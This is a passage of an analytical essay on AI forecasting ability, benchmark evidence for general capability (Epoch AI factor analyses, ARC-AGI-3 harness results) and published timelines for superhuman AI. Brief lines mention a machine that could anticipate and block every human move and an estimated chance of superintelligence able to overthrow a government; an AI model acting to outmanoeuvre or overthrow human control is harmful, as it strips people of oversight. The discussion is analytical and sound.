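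But the method requires knowing the outcome in advance, so it can't be used to make real forecasts. Some of the adjustments also corrected errors in GraphCast itself. When Vonich and Hakim fed the same adjusted starting conditions to Pangu-Weather, error at four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. The result is still a reason to doubt that two weeks is the limit for forecasting large weather systems, though Vonich and Hakim claim only that suitable starting conditions exist.

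Estimates of what is impossible generally deserve some suspicion. By one older calculation, forecasting the weather from past data alone would take about 10³⁰ years of records. That figure is for a forecaster who searches the records for a day like today and copies what happened next. Neural networks learn general patterns instead, and 40 years of records turned out to be enough.

### How far ahead people can see

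Nobody has a comparable theory of how errors grow in politics, but there are good records of people's forecasts. From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran forecasting tournaments with questions such as who would be inaugurated as president of Russia in 2012. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) describes the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which collected over a million forecasts on more than 500 events. Each year the project named the top 2% of its forecasters superforecasters and put them in elite teams.

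Mellers and colleagues (2015), in *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, found that superforecasters stayed accurate two years in a row. If they had merely been lucky, their results would have slipped back towards the average the following year. According to Hindustan Times, the study also found that superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead.

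To discriminate here means to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. This is only part of accuracy. A forecaster who gives 60% to every event that happens and 40% to every event that doesn't has perfect discrimination but a Brier score of 0.16.

The size of the advantage varies between sources. In the 2015 book *Superforecasting*, by Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner, superforecasters looking 300 days ahead are more accurate than other forecasters looking 100 days ahead. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters: A Decade of Stochastic Dominance* (2021) claims a much larger advantage, with superforecasters making smaller errors at 300 days than users of the company's public website made at 30. The company was analysing its own product, and anyone can use the public site. The IARPA questions mostly concerned events between a month and a year away, and the organisers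 chose them so that a reasonable forecast would lie between 10% and 90%, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*.

Even a threefold advantage suggests that forecasting these questions is unlike forecasting the weather. If errors in political forecasts doubled every 30 days, say, then seeing 240 days further would require information 2⁸ = 256 times as accurate. Superforecasters read much the same news as everyone else, so other people were probably failing to use information that was already available. The strongest behavioural predictor of accuracy was how often people updated their forecasts, which depends more on effort than on exceptional intelligence.

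Narayanan and Kapoor, who also reject the idea that AGI is a milestone, predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events, particularly if the humans work in teams (quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*). They argue that human performance is near the limit that chance imposes.

They could be right about the best teams but would have been wrong about most individuals. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues report that teams did better than people working alone in all four years, and that their best formula for combining forecasts beat a control group's simple average by as much as 60%. Astral Codex Ten expects the evidence on the prediction to be decisive within two years. It will be decisive if AI goes far beyond the best human teams. If AI levels off near them, the cause could be an unavoidable limit or the systems' dependence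 on the same news and market prices that people use.

### Forecasts over many years

Tournaments use questions that can be settled soon because organisers want results while participants are still interested. The Metaculus Cup, for example, lasts four months. Governments and companies often need to look ahead years or decades, and Hindustan Times quotes a forecaster at the AI start-up Mantic who thinks human judgement still has an edge over such long periods. Nobody can check this yet, because competent AI forecasters haven't existed for long enough.

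Research on people has the same difficulty, because a proper experiment would take at least ten years to produce its first results, according to Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) is a rare exception. It analyses judgements from 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes in national borders. The researchers deliberately chose things that change slowly, to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of success, so the results may not apply to things that change faster.

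Forecasters can agree on questions like these without being accurate. Astral Codex Ten asked two AI forecasters for the chance that the rate of colds and similar infections in the US will halve by 2040. One answered 7% and the other 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5% to 10%. All three may have relied on the same past failures to produce a vaccine, in which case their agreement is little more evidence than a single forecast would be. Nobody can check the forecasts until 2040.

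Past frequencies are a particularly poor guide when a field is changing quickly. According to Astral Codex Ten, leading forecasters in summer 2026 gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year. A single miss is weak evidence of poor forecasting, since events given a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty, but forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

A quicker test would be to train a model only on text from before, say, 1990 and have it forecast the decades since. It would be difficult to keep every trace of later events out of the training text, and the model would have much less text to learn from.

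### Conditional and causal forecasts

A conditional forecast, P(Y | X), gives the chance of event Y if event X happens, while a causal forecast, P(Y | do(X)), gives the chance of Y if somebody makes X happen. The two can differ a great deal.

Suppose the economy is equally likely to be weak or strong before an election. The opposition wins 80% of the time if the economy is weak and 40% of the time if it is strong. Whoever wins, a weak economy has a 70% chance of being weak a year later, and a strong one has a 20% chance.

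| | If the opposition wins | If the government wins |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a weak economy next year | 53% | 33% |
| The same, if the economy was weak before the vote | 70% | 70% |
| The same, if the economy was strong before the vote | 20% | 20% |

The conditional forecasts in the first row are correct. An opposition victory is a sign of a weak economy to come because it suggests the economy was already weak. But in this example the winner has no effect on the economy, so a voter who read the first row as a reason to support the government would be making a mistake.

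The remedy, shown in the lower rows, is to hold the common causes fixed. Real elections have many of them, such as wars, interest rates and scandals. Ten yes-or-no factors have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human team to forecast but feasible for an AI. Astral Codex Ten reports that at least one company already does something similar, and that nobody has studied how well it works. The method fails if it omits an important cause, and no one can be sure of having included them all.

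Real events cannot settle the matter, because only one party wins and nobody sees what would have happened under the other. Prediction markets have the same problem, since they can refund bets whose condition isn't met but cannot determine which of those bets would have won. Even on ordinary conditional questions, AI systems did significantly worse than on standard questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them in about late 2025.

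### Replaying history in Freeciv

The institute has therefore turned to a world that it can run more than once. Freeciv is a free strategy game, modelled on *Civilization*, in which rival nations found cities, develop technology and fight wars. Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, describe how the test works:

1. Software plays a game to turn 60 and saves it.
2. The forecaster receives a written report on every nation's cities, treasury and technology, with maps.
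3. The forecaster answers questions about turns 90 to 270, such as whether a nation called Komi will have more than 25 cities at turn 240.
4. The game continues and supplies the answers.

For a causal question, the researchers copy the saved game, change one thing and let the copy run. In pilots, they switched a nation's government to a republic or added 500 gold to its treasury. Since nothing else differs at the start, the altered game shows what would happen if somebody made that change, which can't be observed for a real election.

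In the first results, nine models from 2025 had an average Brier score of 0.205 on yes-or-no questions 30 turns ahead, 0.287 at 150 turns and 0.264 at 210 turns. Answering 50% every time would score 0.25, which is better than the models did at 150 and 210 turns. They had little trouble reading the reports, as they answered questions about turn 60 itself almost perfectly. There is no proper human comparison yet, because only ten people took part in a pilot.

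Researchers could also use the game to find the floor on the Brier score. If they ran the same saved game 100 times with different random numbers and an event happened in 70 of the runs, its probability would be about 0.7 and the floor about 0.21. They could then work out how much of a forecaster's error was avoidable. Lee and colleagues propose this but have not yet done it. Forecasters would still be at a slight disadvantage, because the report does not contain everything in the saved game.

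Freeciv's rules never change, and its computer-controlled nations follow fixed rules too. Lee and colleagues warn that skill at predicting these nations may not carry over to opponents who adapt as people do.

### When a better forecast improves a decision

Russell's fourth premise was that more information and longer foresight lead to better decisions. A forecast can improve a decision only if it can change the choice, concerns the effects of acting, and still holds after other people react to it.

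As an example of the first condition, suppose someone organises outdoor concerts in a place where it rains on 30% of days. Moving a concert indoors costs $10,000, and rain on an outdoor concert costs $50,000, so moving is worthwhile whenever the chance of rain is above 20%.

| What the forecaster can say | Average Brier score | Average cost per concert |
|---|---|---|
| Always 30% | 0.21 | $10,000 |
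| 50% on a fifth of days, 25% on the rest | 0.20 | $10,000 |
| 60% on two-fifths of days, 10% on the rest | 0.15 | $7,000 |
| Exactly which days it will rain | 0 | $3,000 |

The second forecaster is more accurate than the first but saves the organiser no money, because 25% and 50% are both above the threshold and the organiser moves every concert anyway. Even perfect foresight is worth only $7,000 per concert, and saving more than that would require a cheaper hall.

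The forecast also has to reach the person who decides. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues recount that before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US joint chiefs of staff put the plan's chance of success at roughly 30%. The chiefs told President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance", which he apparently took to mean more than 30%.

The second condition requires causal forecasts. Astral Codex Ten asked two AI forecasters about a US–China treaty to slow down AI, verified by cryptographic checks on data centres, and got 1% and 2.2%. The author's allies had put much of their money and effort into this goal, and he didn't give up on it. He may have been right, because a 1% chance can be worth pursuing if the benefit is large enough, and the figure doesn't show how much the campaign would change that chance. The campaigners need estimates of how likely the treaty is with and without their work.

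Telling the Future (2026), de Neufville's newsletter, argues that decision-makers struggle to use the probability of a single outcome because they also need to know why it is likely, what would change it and how the alternatives compare. Human forecasters are usually too slow and expensive to answer all these questions. AI may help most by answering them, even if it never becomes more accurate than superforecasters.

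The third condition concerns other people. If a trusted system forecasts that a road will be clear, drivers crowd onto it. If it forecasts a petrol shortage, they fill their tanks and cause one. Opponents can also make themselves unpredictable. If a footballer tosses a coin to decide which side to aim a penalty at, no goalkeeper, human or machine, can guess correctly more than half the time. Russell's description of a machine that anticipates and blocks every human move therefore goes too far, although a machine could still win by having more resources or acting faster.

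### Go and politics

Go meets all three conditions almost perfectly. Every forecast concerns the effect of a possible move, so it bears directly on the choice. The rules determine exactly what each move does, and both players see the whole board. The program includes the opponent's possible replies in its calculations, and it can practise against itself millions of times.

A finance minister has none of these advantages. The minister has no simulator to show what a tax rise will do, and can't try it a thousand times and keep the best result. Voters, companies and rival parties respond in ways that no rulebook lists, sometimes with options nobody had thought of. It may take several years to find out whether the decision was good, and by then people will disagree about how to judge it.

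The weather lies between the two. Nobody can measure it exactly, but it produces new data every day and isn't affected by forecasts. AI has done very well at predicting it, so an exact simulator is evidently not essential. Politics offers much less data, and the people involved read forecasts and can change what they do in response.

### Small advantages, many times over

A defender of Russell's premise can reply that a small advantage adds up over enough decisions, so a machine doesn't need to foresee everything. Suppose a trader wins 51% of even bets and stakes 2% of their money on each. After 100 bets, the trader is only slightly more likely to be ahead than behind, and the typical gain is 2%. After 10,000 bets, the chance of being ahead is about 84%, and the typical trader has more than seven times the original sum. An AI could bet on hundreds of markets every week, while a person who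 needs several hours to research each bet may never make 10,000.

The reply is sound, but such gains are limited. Astral Codex Ten asked the Preseen founder who turned $35 into nearly $2 million whether he could multiply his money by the same factor again in the next seven months. He said he couldn't, because his AI had already taken the easy money and other people's AIs were now competing for the rest. In a market, each successful bet moves the price towards the forecast and leaves less profit for later bets.

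The calculation also assumes that the bets are independent. If one system makes 10,000 decisions with the same blind spot, its mistakes accumulate along with its successes. A bank that used it for every loan could make a small profit for years and then lose everything in one recession.

Small advantages in forecasting should therefore matter most for organisations that make many similar decisions and quickly learn the results, such as insurers, retailers and delivery companies. A government that decides once in a generation whether to go to war would need thousands of years to tell that its adviser was right 51% of the time rather than half the time.

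## Whether superhuman parts make a generally superhuman system

By late 2026 AI could prove theorems that no mathematician had proved, get through more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and forecast the next few months about as well as the best people. A system could do all of this and still be hopeless at running a school. People who expect general superhuman ability to follow usually rely on three premises, often without stating them:

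1. Abilities such as mathematics, reading and prediction have a common cause, so whatever improves one tends to improve the others.
2. Progress on tasks that researchers measure therefore predicts progress on tasks that nobody measures.
3. The remaining gaps are few, or developers can close them.

### What benchmark scores have in common

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed that a single "general intelligence" contributes to performance on all of them. The largest common factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's scores.

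AI models show a similar pattern. Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank the same models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. (One passage of the write-up swaps these two figures, but they are close either way.)

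Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores, or component, that captures the most variation among models. This component accounted for about half the variance, and the benchmarks with the largest weights all counted positively towards it. Only one other component stood out from random noise, and only barely. Models that ranked high on it were good at operating software by themselves but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence "Claudiness".

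Academic factor analyses have found different numbers of factors. In 2023 David Ilić found one general factor, while Ryan Burnell and colleagues found three, for reasoning, comprehension and language modelling.

Epoch AI uses the common factor to build its Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which gives each model an ability C and each benchmark a difficulty D on the same scale. The expected score follows an S-shaped curve:

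score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here a measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 0.1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%, one 10 points better scores 73%, and one 20 points better scores 88%. The size of a point depends on the assumptions in the formula. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares this scale to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100.

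Scores on different benchmarks correlate partly because models improve over time. A model from 2025 beats one from 2019 at almost anything, much as children's shoe sizes correlate with their reading scores because both increase with age. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering a wide range of release dates will therefore tend to show higher correlations. It also used scores from similar models to fill in missing ones, which probably made the common factor look a little stronger than it is.

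A larger problem is that the common factor describes how models compare with one another, not with people. Suppose each new model gains ten points in both mathematics and common sense, so the two abilities are perfectly correlated. If the best people score 100 in mathematics and 300 in common sense, a model that scores 150 in both is far ahead of everyone in mathematics and far behind the best people in common sense. The correlation is a reason to expect that models will eventually pass people at both if progress continues, but not that they will do so at the same time.

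Most adults find simple visual puzzles easy and can only guess at PhD-level science questions, whereas many models have shown the opposite pattern. A single ability score for each test-taker can't account for both results, because whoever had the higher score would be expected to do better on both tests.

The statistics also don't show why the common factor exists. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on everything, so improving it makes a model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many unrelated abilities, which all improve because customers want them and developers pay for the work on each.

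The second premise holds only in the deep world. In the contingent world, an ability improves only if developers work on it. Benchmark scores look roughly the same in both worlds, but Epoch AI counts Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent one. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training material for particular industries may be better evidence, although that training could also improve performance on other tasks.

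### Uneven abilities

People usually call AI "jagged" when it is strong at some tasks and weak at others. Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, prefers "spiky". In October 2026 he told NDTV that AI systems were "in many ways superintelligent" at mathematics but could still fall short in aspects of common sense.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had solved long-standing mathematical problems such as the cycle double cover conjecture, yet scored 7.8% on a set of simple puzzle games. The results for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, are uneven too. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports scores of 100% on a test of exploiting software flaws, 59.3% on realistic office tasks and 41.4% on automating multi-step workflows. Without human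 scores for comparison, these results don't show that Astra is worse than people at office work, and the office tests may just be harder than the software one.

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes tests by the firm Artificial Analysis in which Astra was better than its predecessor at long projects and made up fewer facts, but was worse at banking support, scientific programming and reasoning over long texts. In a purely deep world, a better model wouldn't regress in this way.

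A jagged model's overall ranking depends on which tests are included. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that at Astra's launch, Epoch AI's index put it clearly first, while Artificial Analysis gave it the same score as its predecessor and ranked it below Claude Fable 5.1. The lead also changes from task to task. ASCII.jp's *Gemini、ついに覚醒か グーグル「Gemini 4 Argon」AstraやOpus 5.5超えるベンチマークも* reports that, by Google's own figures, its Gemini 4 Argon beat Astra 84.2% to 71.8% on a test with very long inputs but lost 55.0% to 65.5% on a software engineering test.

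*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, objects to the word "jagged" because it makes the pattern sound random. According to the paper, current systems can automate a field if the underlying model already knows enough about it and the field supplies an exact signal of whether an answer is right. Mathematics meets both conditions, with proof checkers supplying the signal. Forecasting also meets both, but its signal arrives only after the event. Literature reviews have no exact signal, and the tools that wrote about the Spanish plume were accurate but not very insightful. These three fields fit the theory but are far too few to establish it.

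If the theory is right, the second premise is doubtful. A task that a computer can mark is easy to turn into a benchmark and easy to train on. The tasks that researchers measure would then be mostly those on which AI improves fastest, and progress on them would overstate progress elsewhere. Epoch AI mentions a selection effect in the other direction, since benchmarks on which the top models do badly tend to attract attention, though someone still has to be able to score those benchmarks.

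Mertens and colleagues had experienced workers, rather than computers, judge AI's output and found broad improvement. This is the best evidence for the premise, but the improvement was towards a minimally sufficient standard. The feedback that makes a model's work acceptable may not make it better than the work of the best people in the field.

### Skill and the speed of learning

François Chollet, who designed the ARC benchmarks, thinks most tests measure skill when they should measure intelligence. He defines skill as how well a system does a task, and intelligence as how efficiently it learns new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it gets. The Decoder reports that he compares skill to travelling on an existing road network and intelligence to building new roads. A chess program plays very well but cannot learn draughts. By Chollet's standard, superhuman scores in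 twenty fields could all result from developers' expensive work on those fields rather than from the system's own ability to learn.

Learning efficiency matters when inferring general superhuman ability from superhuman parts, because a fast learner can acquire the skills it lacks. If a system can learn any skill as efficiently as people can, it lacks only the skills it has not yet tried to learn.

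Chollet and his colleagues designed ARC-AGI-3 to measure this kind of learning. The test-taker plays a series of small games on a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells, using a few keys and sometimes a pointer. There are no instructions or stated goals, so the player has to find out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. Each level builds on the ones before. The designers avoided words, numbers and anything that resembles an existing video game.

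Players score points for efficiency. If the typical person who finished a level took h actions and the AI took a, the AI's score for that level is (h/a)², with a small bonus for beating people. Taking twice as many actions earns 25%, and taking ten times as many earns 1%, so blind trial and error scores very little. Later levels count for more, and a level that the AI doesn't finish earns nothing.

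Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept only games that at least two of the ten solved completely. The human score of 100% therefore has the same weakness as the one for ARC-AGI-2. OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness in September and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. The main difference between the two is memory. A model normally reasons at length in private before making a move. Under the Standard harness, it loses that reasoning after each move and has to rely on whatever notes it wrote down. The Provider Adapter keeps the reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the conversation when it gets too long.

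OpenAI had already found how much this matters in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol's low score puzzled its researchers. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action and also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. At one character per cell, about 40 pictures of the 4,096-cell grid would fill the record. When the researchers kept the reasoning and condensed old material instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

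ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort with each harness:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

When Astra kept its memory, it had little need for extra reasoning. When it lost its memory, extra reasoning mostly helped, except that low effort did worse than none. Perhaps this is because the harness discarded Astra's private reasoning, and with no reasoning effort there was none to discard.

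The Standard harness score is better for comparing models, because that harness treats every company's model the same way. ARC Prize also thinks a future AGI should be able to succeed with it. But the Provider Adapter score seems fairer for comparing models with people, because the human testers could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier.

Harnesses in general warrant suspicion. In early tests for *ARC-AGI-3*, researchers at Duke University built a harness with some of the public games in mind. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and left it at 0% on another. Much of the intelligence behind the first result came from the people who wrote the harness. This objection applies much less to the Provider Adapter, which contains no advice about the games and, as The Next Web points out, uses documented features open to any developer.

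With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline, on average. ARC Prize had expected efficiency to remain a dividing line between people and AI even after AI could finish the games. On this measure Astra is superhuman compared with the typical member of the public who finished each level. The measure leaves out computing, however. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game, against roughly $13 for a human attempt before bonuses. It also leaves out whatever Astra learned in training, which Chollet's definition would take into account. (People who grew up with video games have a head start too.)

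ARC-AGI-3 was close to the test that Epoch AI wanted, an unusual task that might reveal whether general ability is deep or contingent. In March, models with excellent scores elsewhere could barely play, which suggested that it is contingent. By September the gap had nearly closed. Astra may be a better learner, or OpenAI may have trained it on similar games. The paper suggests that something like this happened with the earlier ARC puzzles, because Google's Gemini 3 used their numerical colour code in its reasoning although the prompt hadn't mentioned it. Pixel Magazine reported that Chollet, who is sceptical of language models, said progress had been twice as fast as he expected.

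A model's first score on a new kind of test is much better evidence of general ability than its successors' scores a year later, because by then developers have had time to prepare for the test.

Even a clean result would cover only a narrow kind of learning. ARC Prize stresses that the games are deterministic and have fixed goals, and it does not claim that Astra is AGI. The sceptic Gary Marcus (2026) agrees in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*. He calls the model impressive and is pleased that it builds explicit symbolic models of the games, an approach he has long advocated. But he says the key unknown is how robust this ability is, and he expects many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

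### Twenty domains

Suppose a forecaster divides intellectual work into 20 domains and gives a future system a 90% chance of being superhuman, or better than the best experts, in each one. The chance that it is superhuman in all 20 depends on how the domains are related.

| How the chances are related | Chance of all 20 |
|---|---|
| Independent | 12% |
| Half shared | 48% |
| All move together | 90% |

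The first figure is 0.9²⁰. The last applies if the system surpasses the experts in either every domain or none. In the middle row, the system's lead in each domain is the sum of a part shared across domains and a part specific to that domain, both normally distributed with equal variance. This is a natural case to try because Epoch AI found that one factor explains about half the variance among models. But that finding can't establish the right figure, because the factor concerns differences between models, not their leads over people.

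In every row, the system is ahead in 18 domains on average. Reporting only that average would hide whether the chance of general superiority is 12% or 90%. If the domains are independent, a forecaster would need to be 99.5% sure that the system is ahead in each one to be 90% sure that it is ahead in all of them.

Definitions that allow exceptions are much easier to meet. Bostrom's "virtually all domains" might permit one or two failures out of 20. If the domains are independent and the chance of success in each is 90%, the chance of at least 19 successes is 39%, and the chance of at least 18 is 68%.

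The number of domains is also arbitrary. If the forecaster split each domain into five and kept the 90% chance for each, assuming independence would give 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about one chance in 38,000, although the system had not changed. Some domains, such as contract law and property law, are not independent.

How closely the domains are linked depends on the forecaster's doubts. If the main doubt is whether AI progress as a whole will continue, one answer settles most of the domains at once. If the doubts are about separate obstacles, such as long-term memory, fields without exact feedback and clumsy robots, each needs its own solution, and the true figure is nearer to 12%.

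Some gaps take very little work to close. Two changes of setting nearly tripled Sol's score on the public games. Claude Opus 5 had scored only 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, but it completed all the levels when it ran in a harness from Nvidia, according to The Next Web. But developers close the easy gaps first. The last few will probably be those where developers lack data or nobody can quickly check an answer, so how fast earlier gaps closed is not a good guide to how long these will take.

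### No free lunch

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that the idea of a generally superhuman system is incoherent, because no intelligence is general, including ours. The group includes Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and a prominent critic of language models.

Their argument rests partly on the no-free-lunch theorem, a mathematical result from the 1990s. Averaged over every possible problem, all methods of learning or searching do equally well, so a method that is better on some problems must be worse on others.

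A tiny example shows why. Someone sees two binary digits and has to predict a third. There are eight possible sequences. Suppose a person always repeats the first digit and a machine always repeats the second:

| Sequence | Person | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | Right | Right |
| 001 | Wrong | Wrong |
| 010 | Right | Wrong |
| 011 | Wrong | Right |
| 100 | Wrong | Right |
| 101 | Right | Wrong |
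| 110 | Wrong | Wrong |
| 111 | Right | Right |

Each is right four times out of eight, and so is any other rule. Now suppose that in the real world the last two digits always match, so only 000, 011, 100 and 111 occur. The machine is then right every time and the person half the time, because the person beats the machine only on 010 and 101, which never occur.

The theorem rules out a method that is best on every conceivable problem, but a machine could still beat people on every problem that anyone has, because it can do worse on the rest. The real world has a great deal of structure, and averaging over all possible problems gives that structure no weight.

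Goldfeder and colleagues also make a more practical argument. Resources are finite, so a system that spreads them over more tasks has less for each. Training on several tasks at once sometimes makes a model worse at all of them. They conclude that we should use different AI systems to predict protein structures and to fold laundry.

This is sensible engineering advice, but people face the same limits with much less energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, and a large data centre can easily supply a machine with a million times as much, or 20 megawatts. So a general machine might be better than a person at every task, even if it is worse at each one than a specialist machine of the same size.

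### Whether people are general

LeCun had argued about this in public before the paper appeared. In December 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wrote that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Universal intelligence means acting well in every environment a computer could simulate, which nobody claims people can do. Hassabis used "general intelligence" to mean the capacity to learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He called brains "extremely general" in this sense, and Elon Musk agreed.

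Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people are not general in either sense. Even if a brain could in principle compute anything, a real person has limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of the possible problems. A simple count supports this. Ten on-off switches have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 settings, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴, or about 10³⁰⁸, possible rules for whether a lamp is on or off at each setting. Nobody could learn more than a negligible share of them.

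However, nearly all of those rules are patternless lists that nobody would want to learn. Hassabis's sense of "general", by contrast, is too easy to satisfy, because a home computer from the 1980s could also compute anything computable if it had unlimited time and storage. A useful standard between these two is how many of the tasks that matter to people a system can learn, and how quickly.

Goldfeder and colleagues largely accept this. They propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence as the goal, meaning a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do and can also learn useful tasks that humans cannot. They would measure it by how fast it learns. Although their paper rejects generality, this goal is very general. It covers everything people do, which is more than Bostrom's "virtually all", but it requires a smaller margin over humans and lets the system learn each skill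 only when it needs it. The paper leaves open how to decide which tasks are useful.

They also allow that a broad system could match the specialists if it contained specialised parts and sent each task to the right one. Many large models already work somewhat like this internally, and a language model can call a chess engine when it needs one. Whether such a collection counts as one system matters for a forecasting question that requires a "unified" one, but matters less to people competing with it for work. The collection needs some part that can identify the type of each problem, since real problems are seldom labelled, and combine the specialists' answers.

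### Ahead wherever people are competent

If people are specialists, they should be easier to surpass. Goldfeder and colleagues observe that Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, and that it isn't particularly hard to write a program that plays far better. To be superhuman in general, a machine needs to beat people at the finite list of things they can do, not master the 10³⁰⁸ rules for ten switches. People may be as far from the limit at some of those things as Carlsen is at chess.

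The list may still be harder than it looks. Goldfeder and colleagues cite Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find easy, such as walking, are often hard for computers, while chess turned out to be comparatively simple. Humans evolved over a very long time to walk, but not to play chess. People are also good at things that hardly anyone thinks to test, such as noticing that a colleague has gone quiet. An AI could be worse than people at many of these things without any benchmark showing it.

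Many definitions leave out physical work. In *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence* (2024), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell doubts that developers can isolate "cognitive" ability and put it in a machine without a body. She cites research suggesting that human thought depends on bodily and emotional experience and on life among other people.

A test proposed by the engineer Steve Wozniak, in which a machine has to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, shows the difficulty. Lifting the kettle is a physical task, but the machine also has to guess which cupboard holds the mugs, a cognitive task that people can do because they have spent their lives in kitchens.

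Success at mathematics is weak evidence against Mitchell's doubt, because mathematics is probably the field in which having a body matters least. A better test would use jobs that consist entirely of talking but depend on physical or social experience, such as coaching a nervous surgeon through an operation by phone or calming two neighbours who are about to fight. If systems that have only ever processed text and images beat the best people at those jobs, there would be much less reason for her doubt. If they stalled there while improving at everything else, many cognitive tasks would turn out to need a body or a life among people.

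## Whether such a system is plausible within a few years

In November 2026, several well-known forecasters brought their dates for superhuman AI forward by years. Their main reason was an outside assessment of the AI company Anthropic, which concluded that the company now improves its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI does much of the work. Most forecasts that put general superhuman ability decades away were made before this assessment. That explains only part of the disagreement, because forecasters are often predicting different events.

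### Current forecasts

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive. They later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their median dates were somewhat later. These are consistent, because a forecaster could give 2027 a 15% chance, more than any other year, and still think superhuman AI probably won't have arrived by 2031.

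Their group, the AI Futures Project, now thinks 2027 is more likely than not for one event. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, distinguish two:

- A Superhuman AI Researcher exists roughly when an AI company would rather rely on AI alone than have the world's best human researchers without any AI.
- Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work.

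The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is more cautious. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he gives the first event a somewhat less than 50% chance of happening in 2027 and warns against treating full superintelligence that year as the baseline. Paul Christiano, who once led safety research at OpenAI and joined the board of its foundation in September, saw about a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow a government will arrive within a year, according to HeadTopics' *「1年以内に超知能誕生の確率は3分の1」 OpenAI財団理事が開発の一時停止を提言*. Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, told NDTV that superintelligence "could" be a year to 18 months away, which is compatible with quite a low probability.

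| Forecaster | Event | Date or probability | When given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turner, in NDTV | Superintelligence | Could be 12 to 18 months away | October 2026 |
| Christiano, in HeadTopics | Superintelligence able to overthrow a government | About 1 in 3 within a year | November 2026 |
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely during 2027 | November 2026 |
| Lifland and colleagues | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 | November 2026 |
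| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI Researcher | Under 50% in 2027 | November 2026 |
| Metaculus | Weakly general AI | August 2028 | July 2026 |
| Metaculus | First general AI system | October 2032 | July 2026 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AGI, by the panel's definition | Median 2050, if it arrives before 2100 | April–May 2026 |
| AI Impacts | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 50% by 2042 | December 2024 |
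| AI Impacts | Full automation of labour | 50% by 2098 | December 2024 |

The Forecasting Research Institute's experts expect AGI even later than their median date of 2050 suggests, because that date assumes AGI will arrive before 2100. They gave a median chance of 80% that it will, which implies roughly a 40% chance (half of 80%) of AGI by 2050.

The people who publish the earliest dates are also self-selected, since someone who expects superintelligence soon has a stronger reason to spend their career forecasting it.

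### How METR measures a task horizon

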